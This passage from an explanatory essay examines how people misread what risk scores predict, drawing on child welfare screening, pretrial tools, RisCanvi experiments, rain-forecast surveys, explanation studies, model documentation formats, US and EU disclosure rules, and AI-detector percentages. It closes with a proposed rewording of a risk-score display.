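where q(θ) is the probability of state θ after seeing the forecast and S(a, θ) is the score for taking action a in that state. Participants also need some idea of how common each state is and how reliable the forecast has been. If they have all this and still choose badly, researchers can ask whether they misread the forecast or read it correctly and chose the wrong action.

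Hullman and colleagues applied this standard to 46 studies of decisions made with AI. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the task.

Green and Chen's predictors had a clear goal, because they earned a bonus based on a Brier score, which on average rewards people most for reporting their true estimate. The decision-makers had no scoring rule. They knew that liberty and risk both mattered but had to decide for themselves how much. Random assignment should have balanced their differing views between the groups, but seeing a risk score may have led some participants to think the researchers wanted them to concentrate on risk. If so, part of the effect came from people interpreting an ambiguous task sensibly. The effect would still be relevant in practice, because judges might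 draw a similar conclusion when their court installs a risk tool.

The problem is worse for studies of *reliance*. By a common standard, people rely on a tool appropriately when they agree with its correct predictions and reject its incorrect ones. When the tool predicts a proxy, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the recorded outcome. This standard can fail in the invented county from earlier, where the tool predicts removal perfectly. Suppose a screener there can identify every endangered child and investigates only those children.

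| Children | Number | Screener's decision | Verdict if researchers use removal as the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and in danger | 60 | Investigates | Appropriate reliance |
| Flagged but not in danger | 45 | Takes no action | Under-reliance |
| In danger without a flag | 40 | Investigates | Under-reliance |
| Not in danger, no flag | 855 | Takes no action | Appropriate reliance |

The screener makes no mistakes about danger, but she would have 85 mistakes in an evaluation based on removal. Someone who copied the tool every time would make 85 mistakes about danger and still get a perfect reliance score.

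The test would be fair if researchers told participants that their answers would be marked against whether each child was removed from home, but it would then measure how well participants forecast removals. To test decisions about safety, researchers need to know which children are in danger. They can know this if they invent the cases, though invented cases are less realistic.

For example, researchers could tell participants how removal and danger are related in the invented county, and deduct 10 points for missing an endangered child and 1 point for an unnecessary investigation. Participants should then investigate when 10p is greater than 1 − p, where p is the chance of danger, so when p is above about 9 percent. A child without a flag has a 40 in 895 (4.5 percent) chance of danger, so participants should normally take no action.

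Suppose that, among children without a flag, callers sound alarmed four times as often when the child is in danger as when the child is safe. An alarmed call then raises the odds of danger from 40:855 to 160:855, a chance of about 16 percent. Participants should override the tool and investigate, and that decision would be right even if the child turned out to be safe.

A design like this could also begin to separate justified doubt from general distrust. Participants with justified doubt would override low scores after alarmed calls but follow them after calm ones, while participants who distrusted the tool in general would mostly ignore its scores after both.

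### Training people to use what the model lacks

To study real cases, researchers need a standard they can apply without knowing whether each child was in danger. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) proposes one that concerns how people reach a decision. It is called *critical use*, and it means a person's ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge that they have and the model lacks. For example, a hotline worker might discount a low score because the caller has described something alarming that the model cannot take into account.

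A randomized online experiment on child maltreatment screening tested whether training could encourage critical use of AI predictions. Participants practiced making decisions with the predictions, faster than real work would allow and with no real families at stake. With this practice, novices came to disagree with the model in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. They also explained their decisions by referring to the written case narratives, which the model could not use.

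The explanations matter because novices could learn to disagree more often without learning when to disagree. That may have happened in an experiment with 234 people reported in *To Err Is AI!* (2024). Participants looked for faults in an AI system, an exercise meant to help them judge when to rely on it. Afterwards they relied on it less, but not more appropriately, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses so early. Training that concentrated on the faults of a placement score could likewise lead hotline staff to rely on it less, even when it was useful.

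Novices can reasonably aim to decide as experienced workers do, but matching them does not show that the decisions are good. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' simulations, experts who shared a prejudice agreed on the same wrong decisions. Training novices to think like such experts would pass on the prejudice. Participants' explanations of their decisions are not conclusive either. A participant may honestly cite a case narrative without knowing what else influenced the decision, just as Green and Chen's participants seemed unaware that the score had changed how they weighed risk.

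Trainers in other fields can check trainees' judgment more directly. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes research on novices learning cancer diagnosis with AI and argues that those who first understand the task accurately will be better able to evaluate later predictions. A trainer can correct a novice's understanding if each practice case has a known diagnosis. A hotline trainer who used foster care placement as the answer would be teaching novices to predict placements, and might lead them to abandon the doubts that critical use is meant to encourage.

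The earlier design project at the Allegheny hotline instead asked workers to help define what trainees should learn and how to measure it. According to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, the researchers wanted to learn what workers in such jobs need and whether the findings also applied to fields such as content moderation. They did not plan to finish or introduce training for the county's own tool.

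### What lay participants can show about professionals

Novices and professionals often respond to predictions differently. In *AI Knows Best?*, people without tutoring experience followed the AI more readily than experienced tutors did. Because the AI was right 80 percent of the time, this made the novices more accurate overall, but they also accepted more of its mistakes. Non-experts in the Sibyl study also reported relying on the model much more than the screeners did. An experiment with lay participants may therefore overstate how readily professionals follow a score.

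Green and Chen cite a study in which experts used algorithmic forecasts less effectively than lay people did. They also cite research showing that judges are prone to many of the same biases as other people, and that drawing financial professionals' attention to risk makes them more cautious, regardless of their experience. These findings make a similar effect among judges or loan officers plausible, but don't show how large it would be.

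Some more direct evidence comes from people with legal training. In an experiment by Starr with 83 law students, a risk assessment led to a longer sentence for a high-risk defendant and a shorter one for a low-risk defendant. In another, by Skeem and co-authors, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. The assessment made them more likely to incarcerate a relatively poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a better-off one. These results resemble Green and Chen's, but neither study measured perceived risk, so the judges may have cared more about risk after seeing the assessment or only changed their minds about who was risky.

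Simulated cases also leave out much of the job. Green and Chen's participants read seven facts about each defendant and finished the experiment in 19 minutes on average. Real bail decisions often take only a few minutes too, but no participant had to face a defendant's family, worry about a newspaper story or explain an override to a supervisor. The Allegheny screener who felt obliged to recommend an investigation was responding to that kind of pressure.

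Because of selective labels, the experiment included only defendants whom courts had released and borrowers whose loans a lender had approved. It could not include defendants whom judges had found too dangerous to release, and their cases might have led to different decisions.

Green and Chen recommend testing a tool on lay people first, then on professionals in simulated cases, and finally in the field. Lay people are easier to recruit in large numbers, and testing with them can reveal a harmful effect before the tool is used on real defendants. A test that finds no harm offers limited reassurance, because the harm may come from something present only on the job, such as a supervisor who counts how often staff override the tool.

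## Experiments on the wording and display of a predicted event

Green and Chen told everyone who saw a score what it predicted, so their experiment can't show whether the description made a difference. To test this, researchers would have to give people different descriptions of the same predicted event, then ask each person what the number means. Most relevant experiments do only one of the two. Some of the clearest evidence that people misread a stated percentage comes from weather forecasts, where the predicted event is as simple as rain.

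### What a 30 percent chance of rain refers to

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. They collected answers both in people's own words and as choices from a list. Everyone considered the same forecast, and the survey measured understanding, not trust or decisions.

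To a meteorologist, a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means that when the weather is like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that a majority gave this answer only in New York. People in each of the European cities judged it the least appropriate answer and preferred "30% of the time", followed by "in 30% of the area".

These answers give the percentage different reference classes.

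| What the 30 percent is a share of | What the forecast then implies | Chance of any rain |
|---|---|---|
| Days that follow weather like today's | It may or may not rain | 30% |
| The hours of tomorrow | About seven hours of rain | 100% |
| The area of the city | Rain in just under a third of the city | 100% |

Both misreadings treat rain as certain, but only over part of the area or for part of the day. How much this matters depends on a person's plans. Someone who thinks the forecast refers to area and will spend the day in one place still has reason to put the chance of getting wet at about 30 percent. Someone who thinks it refers to time and is planning an all-day outdoor wedding will be sure that the guests will get wet.

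The psychologist Susan Joslyn studied the same two misreadings in the United States. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), she explains that a 20 percent chance means rain "on 20 percent of the days with exactly the same atmospheric conditions". She also points out that most other forecasts give a single value, such as a high of 53 degrees, which sounds definite although it is the middle of a range that might run from 49 to 56. People used to such forecasts may expect the percentage to be an amount too, such as a number of hours or an area of land.

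Gigerenzer and colleagues chose cities in countries with different amounts of exposure to probability forecasts. New York's better result fits the idea that people learn from exposure, but the cities differ in many other ways, and Joslyn still describes the misreadings as common. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that experts state the reference class. A forecaster could say that it rains on about 30 of every 100 days that follow weather like today's. Their survey shows why such a sentence might be needed but did not test whether it works.

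### How far a rain forecast resembles a risk score

A "14 percent chance of removal within two years" also leaves its reference class unstated, which is past children with the same score. A worker could take it to mean that the child will spend 14 percent of the two years in foster care, or that one child in a family of seven will be removed. These misreadings are probably less likely than the ones about rain, because removal doesn't come in amounts as rain does. Workers may more easily mistake the percentage for a measure of severity and think that 48 percent means worse abuse than 14 percent.

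In other ways, the rain forecast is a much simpler case. Rain is close to what people care about when they decide whether to carry an umbrella, so there is little gap between the target and the construct. Their decision doesn't affect the weather, whereas an investigation can change whether a child enters care. They also find out the next day whether it rained. A hotline screener might wait two years to learn what happened to a child, and may never find out.

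Screeners have advantages over the pedestrians in the rain survey, such as professional training and frequent practice with the same tool, so the survey can't show how often screeners misread a percentage. It does show that a percentage can mislead people even when they know the event well and the prediction has none of the problems that proxies cause.

### Reading five categories as five equal slices

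Many courts use tools that give a risk category instead of a percentage. In *Requirement 4* of its requirements for such tools, the nonprofit Partnership on AI warns that users might assume the categories divide the full range of risk equally. On a five-point scale, they would then take category 1 to mean a risk of 0 to 20 percent, and category 5 a risk of 81 to 100 percent.

The Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool sorts defendants into five risk categories before trial. Reading these categories as equal slices of probability, with category 1 meaning 0 to 20 percent and category 5 meaning 80 to 100 percent, would be badly wrong. Only 35 percent of defendants in the highest category missed court or had a new arrest before trial. Taken separately, the chance of missing court and the chance of rearrest were each between 0 and 20 percent in every category, so a judge who read the scale as equal slices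 and considered only missed court would have had to put every defendant in category 1.

Colorado's Pretrial Assessment Tool also has uneven risk categories. The lowest covers scores from 0 to 17, and the highest covers 51 to 82. Even in the highest-risk category, 51 percent of defendants appeared in court.

These figures show that the equal-slices reading would be a mistake, but they don't show whether judges read the categories that way. Partnership on AI presents this reading as an intuitive guess and cites a 2018 article by Eckhouse and co-authors. Researchers could test whether judges make the mistake by showing them a category and asking how many of 100 defendants in it will miss court.

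*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) summarizes some related experiments in forensic psychology. Professionals tend to disagree about the boundaries between risk categories and about what probability each category represents. In a study by Hilton and co-authors, clinicians hardly distinguished between a person's absolute probability of violence and their risk compared with others. A child welfare worker who confuses a band with a probability would be making much the same mistake.

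In another study they summarize, participants perceived the risk of violence as higher when researchers stated it as a frequency rather than a percentage. Explaining the target with a frequency, such as "14 in 100 children with this score", could therefore make the reference class clearer but also make the risk seem larger.

### Percentages and ranks in Catalonia

The Justice Department of Catalonia has used a tool called RisCanvi since 2010 to assess people in its prisons. Portela and colleagues built a machine-learning version of the tool's score for violent reoffending and tested several ways of displaying it. The recorded outcome was a return to prison within two years of release.

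Participants read profiles of 11 inmates, each containing 23 facts, which the researchers had created by mixing the records of similar real people. They estimated each inmate's risk of reoffending, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their answer. Control groups never saw the prediction. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, which shows how well participants ranked reoffenders above non-reoffenders. They also recorded participants' confidence and how much automation they wanted, but did not test whether participants understood the scale.

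Of the 247 participants recruited online for the first round, 100 saw the prediction as a category, 99 saw a category and a percentage, and 48 were controls. Participants' final AUC was 0.62 with categories alone and 0.61 with percentages added. This is weak evidence about the displays, because the model's own AUC on these cases was only 0.61, so participants had little to gain from it in either format. The displays may also have differed by more than the percentage. According to an appendix, the second group's screen also listed the facts that most influenced the prediction.

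The second round had 146 new participants. The researchers replaced two cases, which raised the model's AUC to 0.75. They showed 66 people a probability from 0 to 100 percent and 63 people a score from 0 to 10 that ranked the inmate against others. The remaining 17 were controls. The researchers repeated the comparison between the scales in a third online round and with two groups of prison professionals.

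| Participants | AUC with the percentage, before and after seeing the prediction | AUC with the rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Online, second round | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Online, third round | 0.59, 0.67 | 0.64, 0.66 |
| 25 professionals | 0.64, 0.77 | 0.64, 0.67 |
| 14 other professionals | 0.55, 0.70 | 0.56, 0.59 |

Final accuracy was higher with the percentage in all four rows, and also in three smaller groups of students and data scientists. Portela and colleagues conclude that an absolute scale leads to more accurate predictions, but the evidence is suggestive at best. The difference between the scales in the second round was not statistically significant, and the 17 controls in that round had an AUC of 0.65 without seeing a prediction. All the groups also judged the same 11 inmates, of whom only three had reoffended, so one unusual case could have produced the same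 pattern in every group.

AUC also can't detect the misreading that matters most here. Suppose three inmates have scores of 3, 6 and 9 out of 10, and their real chances of reoffending are 8, 15 and 40 percent. A participant who reads the scores as chances of 30, 60 and 90 percent greatly overestimates every risk. But she ranks the inmates correctly, so her AUC is as high as that of someone who knows the real percentages.

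The researchers came closer to testing understanding in focus groups with 13 participants, where they planned to ask what a 10 percent risk and a risk of 2 out of 10 meant. The domain experts, most of whom worked with the Justice Department, thought that extremely low risks were unlikely in practice because almost anyone can commit a crime at some point. The model was predicting a violent offense within two years, so the experts seem to have been thinking of a broader event and a longer period.

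They also considered a risk above 30 percent high, whereas some data scientists did not consider even 50 percent high. People who agree on what a percentage means can therefore still disagree about whether it calls for action. The groups' stated preferences do not settle which scale to use, because the paper reports in one place that participants generally preferred the relative scale and in another that professionals preferred the absolute one.

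### Rewording the predicted event

Of these experiments, the third online round comes closest to testing how to describe a prediction target. In the second round, the researchers had asked the percentage group for the probability that the person would be "arrested for committing a new crime" within two years, which is a broader event than the one the model predicted. They therefore recruited another 148 people for the third round and asked them for the probability of "being incarcerated for committing a new violent crime". An opening screen explained the difference between violent reoffending and reoffending in general. As before, 66 participants saw percentages, 65 saw ranks and 17 were controls.

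Portela and colleagues found that a more exact description of the predicted event did not substantially change accuracy. With the percentage scale, the final AUC was 0.67 under both wordings. But AUC is a poor measure of whether participants understood the description, because it depends only on how their estimates rank the inmates. Prison for a violent crime is rarer than arrest for any crime, so participants who noticed the new wording should have lowered their estimates. If they had all lowered every estimate by 10 points, the AUC would have stayed the same.

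The Brier score, which depends on the size of each estimate, gives a better indication. It averages the squared difference between the estimated probability and what happened (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), so lower is better. In these cases 3 of 11 people, or 27 percent, had reoffended. If participants' estimates averaged 45 percent, lowering each by 10 points would reduce the Brier score by

2 × 0.10 × (0.45 − 0.27) − 0.10² = 0.026

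The actual final scores with the percentage scale were 0.240 before the rewording and 0.239 after it. The initial scores, recorded before participants saw the model's prediction, were almost as close, at 0.265 and 0.263. So participants probably gave similar numbers to two different questions.

Participants may not have noticed the wording, or they may have had violent crime in mind all along. They may also have formed a general impression of how dangerous each person was and turned it into a number, whatever the question. The researchers didn't ask them what they thought they were predicting, so the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. The researchers also recruited people for the two rounds separately instead of assigning them to the two wordings at random.

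The focus groups suggest that people can miss even a clear description. Some professionals believed they were using the same RisCanvi algorithm as at work, although they were clearly told in the introduction to the study that it was a different one. Users could also miss an agency's explanation of its prediction target if the agency gives it only once, on an opening screen or in a training session.

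### A draft study of gauges and icons

*A Balancing Act*, an unpublished working draft by Echeverry from December 2024, tested displays modeled on Allegheny County's tool. The experiment asked participants to act as hotline screeners and classify one invented case as low, medium or high risk. They all saw the same score, 57.5 out of 100, on a gauge or as an array of icons, with either a percentage or a text label. The experiment's methods are too weak to support a conclusion about displays.

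The classifications did not differ significantly between the four displays. Echeverry notes that this could be due to the small sample or poor data. Only 225 of 493 responses passed the acceptance criteria, and the offer of a $5 gift card may have led people to misreport their backgrounds. Participants rated the tool somewhat more useful when it showed a percentage, but this was the only significant difference among ratings of several statements, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

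Even a larger and cleaner sample would not have shown whether the displays clarified the target, because all four groups read that the tool predicted "the risk of an unfavorable outcome occurring to the child" and no participant had to say what that outcome was. One participant chose "high risk" because the score was "more than half", which would suit a probability. Another chose it because the score was "above average", which would suit a rank. Participants could not tell from the description whether a score of 57.5 was a probability or a rank.

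### A stated accuracy and three analogies

Comparing a percentage to something familiar might help people who misunderstand it. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this idea with 281 people who decided whether to approve loans. Participants made each of ten decisions alone, then saw an AI system's recommendation and decided again. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

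The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also learned that the system was 75 percent accurate. The third group saw the 75 percent figure with one of three analogies, which compared it to the reliability of a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against Covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

| Information shown | Participants | Correct final decisions |
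|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 87 | 54% |
| Recommendation and accuracy | 92 | 55% |
| Recommendation, accuracy and analogy | 102 | 48% |

Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people followed the system or how well they distinguished its good advice from bad. Questionnaires showed no difference in trust between the groups. The only significant effect was that people who saw an analogy made more wrong decisions. A follow-up with 248 people, each of whom saw analogies from different domains, also found that analogies were not enough to produce appropriate reliance.

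Participants' written comments suggest that an analogy can backfire because readers bring to it what they already believe about the thing it mentions. One participant usually distrusted weather forecasts and so distrusted the system too. Others knew nothing about French trains. In an earlier experiment by Barilli and co-authors, which He and colleagues describe, analogies made risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 900 both seem smaller but didn't help people tell them apart. However, Galesic and co-authors found that familiar analogies, such as "as a car alarm is to theft", helped people solve medical problems.

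He and colleagues conclude that poor understanding of the accuracy figure does not explain why people relied on the system too little. This goes further than their evidence, because they asked participants how well they understood the system but did not test their understanding. Participants who knew the subject of an analogy well rated their own understanding higher, but those ratings could be wrong.

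Their alternative explanation, that people overestimated their own ability, is plausible. Someone can use a figure of 75 percent to decide whether to follow the system only if she can compare it with how often she would be right alone. In a pilot study without recommendations, 20 people were right 43 percent of the time. The system was right in 7 of the 10 cases in the main experiment, so most participants would have done better by following it every time. But a participant who thought she was right 80 percent of the time would have had good reason to ignore the system, even if she understood the 75 percent figure.

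The result may not apply to every level of accuracy. He and colleagues cite work by Yin and co-authors in which telling people that a system was 60 or 70 percent accurate did not change how much they relied on it, but figures of 90 and 95 percent did. Overall accuracy also does not tell users what the target is, so a hotline worker could know that a tool is 75 percent accurate without knowing what it predicts.

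### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support, even when it is correct and easy to understand. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants read about a home health system that predicted whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression, and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree, which predicts through a series of yes-or-no questions.

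Each participant saw four kinds of explanation. After each, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One statement was about something the explanation showed, and the other was about something related that it left out. The correct answer to the second statement was always "cannot infer".

| Explanation | What it showed | Correct about what it showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
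| Importance chart | Which facts matter most to the model overall | 68% | Whether a fact raises or lowers the risk |
| Map of predictions | How the result changes as two facts vary | 85% | How important those two facts are |
| Counterfactual | A small change that would reverse the result | 53% | How important the changed facts are |
| The model itself | The formula or decision tree | 50% | The combined effect of several facts |

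People did much worse on what the explanations left out. They did best with the counterfactual explanation, getting 39 percent correct, not far above the 33 percent expected from random guessing. They did significantly worse with the other three explanations.

The importance chart shows how the mistake can happen. For the logistic regression, the researchers calculated the length of each bar from the size of the fact's weight, ignoring whether the weight was positive or negative:

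importance of fact i = |wᵢ| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

The bars show the size of each weight but not its sign, so a fact with a weight of 0.6 and one with a weight of −0.6 have bars of the same length, although the first raises the predicted risk and the second lowers it. One statement in the experiment was that, according to the model, increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart can't show whether this is true, so the correct answer was "cannot infer". Participants who answered questions like this incorrectly were more confident than those who answered correctly.

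Some participants may have been using what they knew about health instead of misreading the chart, since it is reasonable to think a higher body mass index makes diabetes more likely. Others may have felt that answering "cannot infer" meant admitting failure. But users of real tools, such as the screeners who tried Sibyl, also have background knowledge and may use it to fill in what an explanation leaves out.

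The results of Xuan and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that the easiest explanations are the most likely to mislead. The importance chart and the map were easier to understand than the counterfactual and led to more unsupported conclusions. But the model itself was the hardest to understand, and participants were not significantly better at recognizing what it left out than what the chart or the map left out. Participants who understood more of what the explanations showed were also no worse at recognizing their limits. Developers therefore have little reason to make an explanation harder to read. They have more reason to state what it does not cover, as Xuan and colleagues suggest, though the experiment did not test whether this would help.

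These explanations described how a model used its inputs, so the percentages can't be applied to explanations of the target. But researchers could use the same kind of questions to test a risk score display. They could randomly assign screeners to see a score of 3 either alone or with a sentence that says the score predicts court-ordered removal within two years and gives how often removal followed that score in past cases. The screeners would then judge statements such as "this child is unlikely to be removed within two years" and "this child is safe at home tonight". If the explanation worked, screeners who saw it would be more likely than the others to answer "true" to the first statement and "cannot infer" to the second. Researchers could also ask the same screeners whether they would investigate, to find out whether understanding the score better changed their decisions.

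## What product documents and rules tell users about a score

Outside an experiment, a screener learns what a score predicts from training, colleagues or the tool maker's documents. Researchers have proposed standard formats for these documents, and regulators in the United States and Europe have made rules about their contents. A document can clarify the target only if it states which event the score predicts, over what period and for whom, and only if the person reading the score sees it. Ideally, it also explains how much the target differs from what that person wants to know.

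### Two voluntary formats

Mitchell and co-authors proposed the *model card* in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model. The card has sections for intended use, data, performance, results for different groups of people, ethical considerations and caveats, but none specifically for the prediction target.

A careful author can still describe the target in a model card. One of the original example cards, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, warns against using the model to detect emotions because the people who labeled the photographs judged appearance, not feelings. That warning separates the proxy (a visible smile) from the construct (happiness). But an author can also complete every section without describing the target. A card for a child welfare score could give its purpose as "assessing risk at a hotline" and report its accuracy for each racial group without mentioning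 that the score predicts removal from the home.

Sendak and co-authors at Duke University proposed the *Model Facts* label in 2020, a single page for clinicians. Their example describes a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The label has separate lines for the outcome (sepsis within the next four hours), the output (a probability from 0 to 100 percent) and the patients (adults in Duke's emergency department). It also includes instructions for using the score and a warning that the score is not a diagnosis. A nurse who read the label would know that a 30 percent risk of sepsis refers to the next four hours and doesn't describe how severe the illness is.

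The label does not mention that the recorded outcome can differ from the illness itself, though a reader might infer this from the definition. Duke counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other criteria, someone had ordered a blood culture. A patient whose infection nobody suspected would not have been counted, just as a child in danger is not counted among removals if nobody investigates.

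### The American rule and its repeal

The American rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies medical records software. Certification is voluntary, but Medicare pays less to many providers who don't use certified software. In 2024, 99 percent of hospitals reported having certified software, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

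In January 2024 ONC published a rule, HTI-1, that required developers to disclose facts, called *source attributes*, about each predictive tool they supplied with certified software. These included a description of the tool's output, its intended patients and users, its intended role in decisions, and its known limitations. In a letter defending the requirement, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

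The list nearly required developers to explain the target, but they could still describe the output as "a probability of sepsis" without giving a time window or saying how sepsis was identified in the training records. "Known limitations" was the obvious place to disclose that a tool predicted costs instead of illness, although no item specifically required this. The software only had to let certain users look up this information, not show it beside the score.

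ONC proposed dropping the requirement in December 2025, about a year after hospitals began receiving software that met it. ONC gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2025). Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC also knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. In 2024 it had estimated that the rule could save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis models, but it now concluded that the expected benefits were not appearing. It added that the requirement burdened innovation and applied to makers of certified software but not to many companies selling similar tools.

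The claim about clinicians' time is plausible, since hotline teams in Colorado had only minutes for each report. But ONC took it from a letter by the developers' trade association, whose members bore the cost of the rule. The lack of public evidence is also a weak reason to think that nobody looked at the source attributes. ONC defended a different proposal in the same document by citing developers' counts of how often clinicians used another feature, including 66 million medications that one company's customers had reconciled between records. It gave no such count for source attributes, so readers can't tell whether usage was zero or nobody had published a figure.

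If no clinician ever opened the information, its placement might have been the reason. A user who has to leave a patient's record to find out what a score predicts will seldom do so, particularly if she thinks she already knows. ONC could have required one line about the target next to the score. That would have been a smaller burden than the full list, though nobody knows whether it would have worked better.

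The proposal as a whole drew more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. ACR, a medical association, asked for another way to inform users about the quality of predictive tools if ONC removed those requirements. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians also objected that they would have to vet AI tools without standard disclosures.

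ONC's final rule of October 28, 2026 deletes every source attribute requirement, as proposed, along with a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. It removes only 14 of ONC's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 proposed. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026. ONC has said that it may address AI oversight again in a later rule.

Developers may still publish the information, and hospitals may ask for it in their contracts. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers to check their remaining obligations under customer contracts, nondiscrimination law and, for some products, Food and Drug Administration rules. A large hospital system can probably insist on a proper description of the target, but a small clinic has less bargaining power and may not know to ask for one.

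### What Article 13 requires in Europe

The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of score than the American rule did. The uses it classes as "high-risk" include credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Article 13 requires the maker of a high-risk system to give instructions to the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system. The instructions must describe the system's intended purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, they must include information that helps deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately.

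A regulator could reasonably read that last duty as requiring disclosure of the predicted event and the time window, because nobody can interpret a score of 17 without them. But Article 13 does not explicitly list either one, or mention the difference between a proxy and the user's goal.

Other parts of the Act come closer to addressing that gap. Article 10 requires developers to consider what their data "are supposed to measure and represent", which is a question about construct validity. Annex IV requires technical documentation of what the system is designed to optimize. But developers prepare that documentation for regulators, so a developer might explain there that its model predicts removal as a stand-in for harm, while mentioning only "risk to the child" in the instructions.

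The instructions go to an organization, which may not pass them on to the person using the system. Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring a design that lets the people overseeing a system interpret its output correctly. A maker could meet that requirement with a clear display or rely on training for these people.

None of this has been tested in practice yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most of the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

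| | Event and time window | People concerned | Distance from the user's goal | Where the user finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | No section for either | Partly, under intended use and data | Possible under caveats | Separate document |
| Model Facts label | Both, in the sepsis example | Yes | Only by studying the definition of the outcome | Separate page for clinicians |
| US rule, until December 28, 2026 | Output required, window not listed | Yes | Possible under known limitations | Within the software, for users who look it up |
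| Article 13 | Neither listed, though arguably needed to interpret the output | Partly, under purpose and performance | Not listed | Instructions to the organization |

The papers that introduced the model card and the Model Facts label include no comprehension test, and neither do ONC's reasons for dropping its rule. ONC wrote that it had found no published research showing that the disclosures improved how health care organizations evaluate and use AI. ONC did not address whether clinicians who read the disclosures understand a score any better.

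### A percentage with two meanings

Software that tries to detect machine-written text shows how much a missing explanation can matter. Suppose a teacher runs an essay through a detector and sees "40% AI". This might mean that the software attributes 40 percent of the text to a machine, or that there is a 40 percent chance that a machine wrote the essay. In the second case, a human author is more likely.

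Companies that sell AI detectors use both meanings. Turnitin, whose detector many universities have used, defines its percentage as the share of qualifying text that its model judges likely to be AI-generated. Originality.ai, which sells a detector to publishers and website owners, has explained its percentage as the model's confidence that the text is AI-generated, and has warned customers against reading it as a share of the text. A teacher who switched from one product to the other could easily assume the percentage still meant the same thing.

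Turnitin's figure is also a percentage of only the "qualifying text", which is easy to miss. Qualifying text means ordinary prose and leaves out material such as lists and code. In a 1,000-word submission with 500 words of prose, a score of 40 percent refers to 200 words, not 400.

The company explains the percentage in the report that teachers see and in its online guides, which directly addresses the two meanings. It also now shows an asterisk instead of a number for results between 1 and 19 percent, where it found false alarms to be more common. This addresses a separate problem, that a small number can look more reliable than it is.

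Neither change tells a teacher how likely it is that a student cheated, which is usually what she wants to know. Suppose a detector shows "100%", meaning that the whole text is AI-generated, for 90 percent of machine-written essays and 1 percent of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, it flags 90 of them and 9 of the 900 human essays, so about 91 percent of the flags are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are machine-written, it flags 9 of them and about 10 human essays, so more than half of the flagged students wrote their own work. Even when the detector is right about who wrote the text, whether the student cheated also depends on what the teacher allowed.

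### Rewriting "Risk: 17 of 20"

A child welfare tool could replace "Risk: 17 of 20" with four lines. The numbers here are invented.

| Text on the screen | What supports it |
|---|---|
| **Predicts:** a court will remove the older child from home within two years, if the agency investigates this report. | Design judgment. The closest experiment found no clear effect. |
| **Past cases:** of 100 investigated children with this score, 22 entered foster care within two years and 78 did not. | Some experimental support, but weak. |
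| **Does not measure:** whether the child is safe tonight, or harm that does not lead to removal. | Design judgment. |
| **Use it to help decide:** whether to send an investigator. It does not include the details of today's call. | Design judgment. |

The first line replaces the word "risk" with an event, a time window and the decision that the prediction assumes. It also identifies which child the score is for. In Catalonia, a more exact description of the predicted crime barely changed people's estimates, so this line will probably have little effect on its own, but the other three lines make little sense without it.

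The second line replaces a rank with a frequency. The Catalan comparison of percentages with ranks supports this change, but it did not test understanding. The line also names the reference class, as Gigerenzer and colleagues advise, though their advice is untested. Because a frequency may make the risk seem larger, the line includes the 78 children who did not enter care, but it is a guess that this would offset the effect.

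The number also depends on which past cases are counted. Suppose 1,000 children scored 17 in earlier years. The agency investigated 600, of whom 132 entered care, and took no action on the other 400, of whom 20 entered care after a later report. The rate is 22 percent among investigated children and about 15 percent among all of them. The first line assumes an investigation, so the second line has to use 22 percent. Even that rate may be too high for some new cases, because staff probably investigated the more worrying reports.

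The third line is meant to stop a screener from taking a low score as a sign of safety. It follows an untested suggestion by Xuan and colleagues.

The last line is for workers who understand the forecast but don't know what to do with it. It has to match office policy. If a score of 17 triggers an investigation by default, and only a supervisor can override it, "help decide" is false and the screen should state the policy. No wording will satisfy a screener who objects to what the score predicts.

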